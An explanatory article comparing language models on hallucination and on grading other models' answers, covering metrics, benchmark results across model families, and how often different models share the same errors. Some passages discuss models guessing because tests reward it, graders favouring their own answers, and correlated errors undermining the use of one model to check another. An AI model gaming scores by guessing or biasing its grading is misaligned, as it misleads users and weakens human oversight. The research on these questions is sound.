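# Comparing language models on hallucination and grading: when does one model's result hold for others?

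## What does it mean to say that a failure holds across language models?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to answer questions and draft documents, and researchers also use them to grade answers written by other models or by people. The models make mistakes in both roles. Some studies of these mistakes test a single model and describe the result as a fact about language models in general. Whether one model's result can support such a claim depends on what "in general" means.

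In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write six short literature reviews on mental disorders. The researchers could find no real publication for 35 of the 176 citations (19.9%). The rate was higher for the two conditions with a smaller literature: 17 of 60 citations on binge eating disorder and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder, compared with 4 of 68 on depression. The paper's full title contains the words "Using Large Language Models", and its conclusion is about citations from language models in general, but the study tested only GPT-4o, in June 2025, and ran each prompt once. The researchers list this among their limitations and warn that other models may behave differently. A reader may still come away believing that language models in general invent references, although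 the study shows this only for GPT-4o.

### How a model answers, and why some answers are false

Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, put one token at roughly three quarters of an English word. Given a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

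$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{i} P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable token, so the model can give different answers to the same question on different tries.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Later stages use example answers and human ratings to steer it towards following instructions. No stage involves looking up facts. The model writes invented references as fluently as real ones, because both are plausible strings of authors, title and journal.

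A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model that has no good answer can instead *abstain*, by declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown. Two models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates if one abstains more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

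The *wrong-answer share* is wrong answers divided by all questions, which here is 75% for the first model and 26% for the second. The *hallucination rate* measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one. It is wrong answers divided by all replies that were not fully correct, which gives 75/76 (99%) for the first model and 26/78 (33%) for the second. OpenAI, however, uses "rate of hallucinations" for the wrong-answer share, so two published rates are comparable only if their denominators match.

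Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute much of models' guessing to how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, and developers select models by their scores.

### False about the world, or false about a text

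Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate *factuality* from *faithfulness*. A factuality error conflicts with the real world or has no basis in it. In their examples, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone, and a model claims that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness error conflicts with what the user supplied. For example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountains. Huang and colleagues also count replies that ignore the instruction or contradict themselves as unfaithful.

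A summary can be unfaithful without being false if it adds a true fact missing from the passage. It can also be faithful but false if it repeats the passage's own mistake. A grader can check faithfulness using only the supplied text but needs outside evidence to check factuality. GPT-4o's invented citations were factuality errors, so a low error rate on summaries would have been weak evidence about how often the model invented citations, even if that rate had been measured on GPT-4o itself.

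### What a grader does

Measuring hallucination requires deciding which replies are wrong. For references, a fixed procedure can make most of these decisions. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four bibliographic indexes for every title, reviewed the near matches by hand, and used no language model to classify the replies. Free-text answers can seldom be checked this way, so researchers often have another model mark them. A model in that role is a *grader*, or in many papers an "LLM judge". It can mark in three ways.

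A grader can compare an answer with a *reference answer* supplied by the researchers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a grader on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference answer and in 3 of 20 with one. In one case, it could solve the problem when given only the question, but made a mistake when it also saw the faulty answers. The test was tiny and the model is old, but the reasoning behind it still stands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reference answers for factual tasks on which the grader's own knowledge may be unreliable.

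A grader can work through a *rubric*, a list of requirements, giving a yes or no for each, and a rule then combines these verdicts. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an answer passes only if every check gets a yes. HealthBench, a medical test used in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), has 48,562 separate requirements for 5,000 cases. Each requirement has a weight, and an answer loses points for meeting some of them. In a looser variant, the grader has no list and gives a single score, say from 1 to 10.

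A grader can also *choose between two answers* to the same question, with a tie allowed. Because graders may favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. This method ranks models but doesn't measure how good each one is in absolute terms, since the better of two answers may still be false. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 325 for 26.

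The grading format can change how good a grader a model appears to be. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a study in which GPT-5.4 came closer to attorneys' rankings when it compared pairs of answers than when it filled in a rubric. The claim that GPT-5.4 is a good grader is therefore incomplete without the grading format, even before considering biases such as a preference for the grader's own answers.

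### Which "model" did the study test?

A name such as GPT or Claude can refer to at least four things.

- A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are one family.
- A *snapshot* is one dated, fixed version of a model, such as the version of GPT-5.4 Thinking that OpenAI tested for its launch document. In that document OpenAI takes the scores of older models from their latest versions, and notes that these may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. One name can thus cover several snapshots with different results.
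- A *configuration* is a snapshot together with its settings: reasoning effort, temperature, instructions and tools. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Sonnet 5.5 works as a grader in a closed session, where it can read one input file, write one output file and do nothing else. With web search switched on, it would be a different configuration.
- A *product* is what a user reaches. ChatGPT is one: it combines one or more models with instructions, search, filters and routing, the step that decides which model handles a question.

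These distinctions matter for the reference problem. Sharpton and colleagues point out that an assistant with web search can find a reference where a bare model can only predict one, although the assistant may still misread what it finds. Linardon and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues both tested GPT-4o, but in different ways. Linardon and colleagues asked for whole reviews in fresh chat sessions, while Topaz and colleagues used a programming interface without web search and asked for one missing reference at a time. If their results for GPT-4o differed, that alone would not show that either study was mistaken, because they used the model differently.

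### Three meanings of "the failure generalises"

Suppose a study finds a failure in one configuration and its authors say that the failure generalises. They could mean any of these:

1. *Same rate.* Other models fail about as often.
2. *Same pattern.* Other models fail more often under the same conditions, for example on rare facts, whatever their overall rate.
3. *Same errors.* Other models fail on the same items and in the same way, with the same false answer.

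Grading errors fall into the same categories. Two graders may wrongly pass the same number of answers, be lenient towards the same kind of answer, or pass the exact same false answer.

A weaker claim is that the failure occurs in other models at all, whatever its rate. For invented references, this is true of all 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested. But the share of references that were invented ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, so one model's rate can't be assumed to hold for others. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) also found a wide range, from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten commercial models.

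Models can share a pattern of failure even when their failure rates differ. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models Wikipedia passages with questions in four languages and counted the answers that contained unsupported material. All five did worse in Icelandic than in English. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, included unsupported material in 7% of its English answers and 60% of its Icelandic ones. For the largest, a Cogito model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 3% and 19%. Part of the gap may come from the detector, a trained classifier that Thoresen and Smart warn may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text.

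For rare facts there is a mathematical argument as well. Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no rule behind them, such as birthdays. Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $sr$ the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. Then, with probability of at least 99%, a model fresh from pretraining has an error rate of

$$err \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

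Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday). The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text it learned from. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If 20% of a billion examples are one-offs, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, and the model must err on roughly 19% of such questions, less $\delta$.

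This bound holds for any training method, which testing a single product could not establish. But it describes models only before the later training stages, which can teach them to abstain. It also fits the opening case badly. Published works usually get many mentions, so few references should appear only once, yet models still invent references. Kalai and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a neural network may store titles poorly.

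The bound also does not predict *which* false answer a model will give. On 11 November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and each was different. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports asking a single model three times for Kalai's birthday and getting three different wrong dates. When a model does not repeat its own error, a different error from another model is weak evidence of how alike the two are.

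A made-up test of ten questions separates the three meanings. The letters stand for particular false answers.

| Question | Kind of fact | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common | wrong (p) | right | wrong (p) |
| 2 | common | right | wrong (q) | right |
| 3 | common | right | right | right |
| 4 | common | right | right | right |
| 5 | common | right | right | right |
| 6 | rare | wrong (r) | right | wrong (r) |
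| 7 | rare | wrong (s) | right | wrong (t) |
| 8 | rare | right | wrong (u) | right |
| 9 | rare | right | wrong (v) | right |
| 10 | rare | right | right | right |
| Total wrong | | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Models A and B both have an error rate of 30%. They also show the same pattern, with one error on common facts and two on rare ones, but they miss different questions. Models A and C miss the same three questions and give the same false answer to two of them. These differences are visible only in the individual answers, because all three models have the same averages.

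Ten questions are too few to prove much. If each model's three errors fell at random, two models would have no missed questions in common 29% of the time (35 chances in 120). They would miss the same three questions, as A and C did, one time in 120.

The difference matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. A and B disagree on six questions, including all three that A gets wrong. A and C disagree only on question 7, so checking A against C makes the false answers p and r appear to be confirmed. Sharpton and colleagues recommend consulting a second model when the stakes are high, but they treat agreement between models as weak evidence of accuracy.

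## How much do hallucination rates differ when models get the same questions?

In late 2025 five leading models answered the same 6,000 factual questions, and their hallucination rates ran from 26% to 88%. The questions come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from Artificial Analysis, which measures AI models and publishes the results. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, the humanities and the sciences. The models had no search or other tools, and were told that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly.

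A grader, then one of Google's Gemini models, sorted each reply into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal, "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention.

### Different measures from the same answers

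Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ the partially correct ones, $i$ the incorrect ones and $a$ the abstentions. Artificial Analysis publishes three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The wrong-answer share is not on the list, but it follows from the other figures:

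$$\frac{i}{c+p+i+a} = (1-\text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, both answered 39% of the questions fully correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. The hallucination rate is the share of the other 61% that a model answered wrongly. Grok 4's rate was 64%, so it gave wrong answers to 0.61 × 0.64 = 39% of all questions. GPT-5's rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 49%.

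When two models are equally accurate, the one with the higher hallucination rate also gives more wrong answers, but this need not hold when their accuracy differs. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13, a hallucination rate of 88%, and accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, or about 53%. It therefore answered about 40% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly.

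The table adds two Claude models from Anthropic. The 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test. The wrong-answer shares, the figures in the fifth column and the approximate net scores are calculated from the published numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
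|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 40% | 43% | 13 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | about −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate and the lowest wrong-answer share, but when it does answer, it is more likely to be wrong than any other model in the table. It abstains on most of the questions it can't answer, but it can answer so few correctly that wrong answers still make up a large share of those it gives. The wrong-answer share is the best measure of how often a model will mislead someone over a day of hard questions, while the fifth column is more useful for deciding whether to believe a single answer. The hallucination rate is the best of the three for comparing how often models answer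 when they don't know, but it is a poor guide to how many errors a user will see.

The net score also reflects a judgement that a wrong answer should lose as much as a right one earns. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model which abstained on every question would score 0 and come fourth of the 36 models they tested, and they suggest a penalty of half a point as an alternative. If the penalty is instead raised to a little more than twice what a right answer earns, Haiku overtakes Claude 4.1 Opus. Both models then score far below zero, though, so a user would do better not to ask either of them questions this hard.

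Chance explains little of these gaps. Across ten repeated runs of a sample of models, net scores had a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably before scores were multiplied by 100, which would make it half a point. The subject of the questions matters more. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Among models whose size is public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

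### The order of the families a year later

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which it says has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that too many models could answer, then corrected some of the rest and added new ones. It also changed the grader. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so a model with 50% on the old set and 45% on the new one has not necessarily got worse. Comparing the order of the models is safer, although removing easy questions can change that too.

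On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* board, the highest accuracy belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in the configuration labelled "Max, Default Fallback". It got 79% right and has a net score of 67. The difference between the two, 12%, is its wrong-answer share. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, and the true rate could lie anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

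Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. The share of questions it answers wrongly can't exceed that rate, so it is at most about 4%, whatever the model's accuracy. If Argon got 60% of the questions right, the share would be 1.6%. Its accuracy can be at most about 66%, because the board's three best net scores (67, 65 and 64) all belong to configurations of Claude Fable 5.2, and with so few errors, a higher accuracy would put Argon's net score above 64.

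Out of 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones, while Argon gives at most about 660 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Argon's share of wrong answers is at most a third of Claude's, and its hallucination rate is about a fourteenth. Claude has the higher accuracy and the better net score. A user who checks every answer loses little by choosing Claude, but one who can't check has reason to prefer Argon.

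A model can have a very low hallucination rate without knowing much. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' mid-2026 leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) places Argon level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability and credits Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

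The leading model families changed places more than once between November 2025 and late 2026. In the earlier of two Artificial Analysis leaderboards from that period, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In the later one, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate.

| Board | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
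|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude models |
| Later in 2026, original questions | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
| Late 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon |

Claude models generally hallucinated less than Gemini models on this test in November 2025, but by late 2026 this was no longer true of the families' leading models. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate was higher than GPT-5's. A year later, two Gemini models had the lowest rates on the leaderboard, and Claude had the highest accuracy. The new questions could explain why models with similar rates swapped places, but they are unlikely to explain a move from one end of the ranking to the other.

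Having seen the published questions in training can't explain much of the models' ranking. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the published and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

### When two developers tested each other's models

Developers also found a large difference in abstention when they ran the tests themselves. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models abstained on up to 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests.

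In one test, six models were asked for facts about real people, such as a birth date, a spouse or a short biography, and their replies were checked against a database. Any reply with a wrong detail counted as a hallucination. Both Claude models had very low hallucination rates, but they abstained almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. The o3 model gave more than twice as many fully correct replies as the Claude models, but also more false ones. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, did best of the six. When asked how "the allegations" had affected the career of the poet Asa Benveniste, o3 replied that they had no effect because he died in 1990, which wrongly accepted that there were allegations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise, and the Claude models declined to answer.

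The other test was SimpleQA without web access. The OpenAI models nearly always attempted an answer, and they gave both more right answers and more wrong answers than the Claude models. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, which suggests that they were about equally reliable when they answered and differed mainly in how often they answered.

Models that abstained more were not always better at judging when to abstain. On questions about music, Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the time and Opus 4 declined 62%. Per hundred questions, Sonnet gave about 14 wrong answers and 5 right ones, while Opus gave about 19 of each. Sonnet therefore gave fewer wrong answers overall, but only 25% of the answers it gave were right, compared with half for Opus. Abstentions also don't always reflect doubt. When asked where the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married,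 Sonnet declined on grounds of privacy, while Opus correctly named the palace.

OpenAI warns that "it is therefore not appropriate to draw sweeping claims from these results." It knows its own models better than Anthropic's and made only minimal adjustments to its tests. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for ChatGPT, which puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. OpenAI also suggests that its models may do worse without web search because their training assumed it would be available. It says the questions are almost trivial for current models with browsing on. The direction of the result is still credible, because AA-Omniscience found the same contrast a few months later with different questions, newer models and a tester that sells neither family.

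### Another test of memory

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on four kinds of factual task. Most of the researchers work at Google. The task closest to AA-Omniscience has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The answers are all in Wikipedia, but the researchers kept only questions that five openly available models all got wrong.

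They report accuracy and the share of abstentions, from which the other measures can be approximated. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the questions correctly and abstained on 1.4%, so it answered about 22% wrong. That was the second-lowest share of wrong answers among the 15 models. Yet its hallucination rate was about 94%, among the three highest, because it gave wrong answers to about 22 of the 24% of questions it didn't get right. GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% and answered 31% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 70%. Gemini 3 Pro again had the higher hallucination rate but fewer wrong answers, this time on a different set of questions.

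Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus appear both here and in the AA-Omniscience table above. They rank in the same order by accuracy on both tests, but the gaps between them differ. Claude 4.1 Opus was 3 points behind GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience and 22 points behind on the FACTS questions. AA-Omniscience covers professional knowledge and FACTS covers things that many people look up, so Claude 4.1 Opus may have been weaker on trivia. GPT-5 had a higher hallucination rate than Grok 4 on AA-Omniscience but a lower one on FACTS, where Grok 4's rate was about 81%.

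The abstention figures also suggest that models in the same family are not equally cautious. Claude 4 Sonnet abstained on 45.1% of the questions, while Claude 4.5 Opus abstained on 14.0%, only slightly more than GPT-5. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had the highest abstention rate of any model, at 67.6%, five times that of GPT-5.

### Other abilities, other rankings

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, tests whether models stay faithful to a text they are given, rather than whether they recall facts from memory. On its new dataset, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, using only what the article contains. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declined to summarise, so its denominator differs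 from that of AA-Omniscience.

On Vectara's summarisation test, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. That same month, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the three lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience because it abstained. A model seldom has reason to abstain when summarising an article it has been given, and Vectara gives no credit for abstaining. It is less clear why reasoning models did poorly. They may add their own conclusions, which the instructions forbid.

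FACTS also has a task of this kind, in which models write long answers based on a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro came fourth of 15 there, with 69.0%, almost level with second place. FACTS and Vectara disagree partly because Vectara tested many small models that FACTS left out, and partly because they define failure differently. In FACTS, Cheng and colleagues fail an answer that is faithful but too vague to be useful, such as one saying that the Great Depression had "many causes and effects". Vectara checks only whether the summary contains unsupported material, and it limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length, so a short, bland summary can do well there and still fail on FACTS.

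The graders may add to the disagreement. When Cheng and colleagues compared their two graders with human raters on 320 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the humans on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%. A grader that marked every answer as faithful would have agreed with them on about 79%, though it would have caught none of the unfaithful answers. A difference of a few percentage points between models on this task is therefore weak evidence that one hallucinates less than the other.

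Because FACTS gives the same 15 models several tasks, it allows a direct check on whether one ranking predicts another. The third task lets models search the web, all with the same search engine. If 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the published scores give these rank correlations:

| Tasks compared | Rank correlation across 15 models |
|---|---|
| Memory and supplied document | 0.28 |
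| Memory and web search | 0.23 |
| Supplied document and web search | 0.04 |

The fifteen models showed no strong common ranking across the tests, though fifteen are too few for precise figures. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth when answering from memory and fourteenth with a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with a document, second from memory and thirteenth with web search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search, but on different questions. The scores measure accuracy, so incomplete answers and abstentions count as failures along with false statements. Even so, the results make it unlikely that models have a single trait of "factual reliability" that one test could measure for all purposes.

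The fourth task, answering questions about images, measures false statements separately from omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts in 67.7% of its answers, compared with 59.9% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 avoided contradicting the facts in 64.7% of its answers, compared with 58.8% for Gemini. Gemini has the higher overall accuracy, but GPT-5 would rank ahead of it on false statements alone.

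Some patterns recur across models. Vectara found consistently higher hallucination rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles. In OpenAI's tests, nearly all the models did worst on music and entertainment and relatively well on history. Results from one model are therefore a better guide to which material will be hard for another model than to how often that model will fail.

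Test makers can also unintentionally change how models rank by discarding certain questions. Cheng and colleagues built part of their search task by discarding questions that Gemini could answer with a search tool, and they removed from the whole task any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without one. Because such filters remove questions that a model gets right, they lower its score and are likely to lower the scores of related models. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked thirteenth in web search, although Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the same questions.

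## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models with equal hallucination rates can still miss different questions, as in the made-up ten-question test. To find out how often real models make the same mistakes, researchers also need to know how much agreement would arise by chance.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure of whether two models make the same mistakes, because it also counts the questions both get right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of the questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Two models with 50% accuracy and unrelated errors will match on 50%. The first pair matches more often only because its models are more accurate.

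One solution is to look only at the questions both models get wrong and count how often their answers match. If a question has $k$ options, two models that pick wrong options at random will match with probability $1/(k-1)$, which is one time in three with four options and one time in nine with ten.

### Agreement on wrong options

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards that release each model's answers. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the other is Stanford University's HELM.

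| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% | 100% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models were nearly identical. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one was built on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer also gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. Choosing models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that the models are different.

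Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other features stay fixed. The last row below is the sum of the regression's three accuracy terms.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: average accuracy, different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
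| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared company. On Hugging Face, where the models are open and developers often build on each other's work, a shared company or architecture mattered slightly more than accuracy. The features explained 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face.

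Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because models rarely choose each wrong option equally often. Suppose that models which miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two such models will match on 54% of their joint errors (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) even if their choices are otherwise independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by comparing each pair with the answers that other models gave to the same question. That is the right baseline for finding out whether two models are unusually alike. But it discounts too many shared errors for someone who uses a second model to check the first, because the check will miss wrong answers that every model tends to choose.

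Evidence from numerical scores is harder to interpret, because an odd human rating or an event that nobody expected makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65 on average for pairs from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human forecasting figures come from earlier research, so that comparison is loose.

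### A measure of similarity, and a link with capability

Kim and colleagues' measure ignores whether two models miss the same questions in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of similarity in one number, which they call CAPA. It starts with the observed agreement. For each question $x$ in the test $D$, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option $o$, add up the products, and average over all the questions:

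$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Comparing models by their probabilities avoids treating a near-tie as a complete disagreement. If one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ but their probabilities are almost the same.

The next step is the agreement expected from two unrelated models. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let $m$ be the average of $1/(k-1)$ over the questions:

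$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,m \qquad \text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

A value of 0 means as much agreement as between unrelated models of the same accuracy, and 1 is the maximum.

The made-up models A, B and C from the ten-question test each got seven questions right. If every question had four options, the expected agreement would be 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. A and C gave the same answer to nine questions, so their CAPA is (0.9 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.79. A and B gave the same answer to only four, so their CAPA is −0.25. On Kim and colleagues' measure, A and C score 67%, while A and B have no score because no question was missed by both.

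Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models on two multiple-choice tests. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

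This result agrees with the accuracy effect that Kim and colleagues found but doesn't independently confirm it, because both teams used answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. HELM is a separate source of data.

### Could faulty answer keys explain it?

If a test's answer key lists B but the correct answer is C, good models will choose C and all be marked wrong, so some of their apparent agreement on errors would be agreement on the correct answer.

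*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, many with ten options. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, by at least three standard deviations. All 37 models got 160 of the questions wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of the seven the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When nearly all models agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, a faulty key is therefore a more likely explanation than a shared mistake. On the other 153 questions, agreement ranged from about chance level to near-unanimity. Bradley regards faulty questions as exceptional, but gives a count only for those seven.

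Suppose models always agree with each other where the key is wrong, and otherwise match only by chance. Bad keys would then have to cause about 34% of all joint errors to produce the 42% agreement on Hugging Face, and 40% to produce the 60% on HELM. A typical pair in Bradley's data had about 4,600 joint errors, so for the objection to hold, roughly 13% of the test's keys would have to be wrong, which seems too many.

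The objection is stronger for the most capable models. The pair with the fewest joint errors had 994, and bad keys on 3% of the test would be enough to produce 42% agreement for that pair. Two perfect models would "fail" only where the key is wrong, and they would agree every time. Bad keys could therefore explain part of why similarity rises with capability, even if they can't explain shared errors in general.

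Questions with reliable answer keys offer a more direct test of whether wrong keys explain the correlation in models' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether single statements were true. On a dataset of simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", where the key is almost never wrong, the models' errors still correlated at 0.28, compared with 0.24 on the dataset with the least reliable key. If wrong keys were the main cause, the correlation should be higher on the dataset with the least reliable key.

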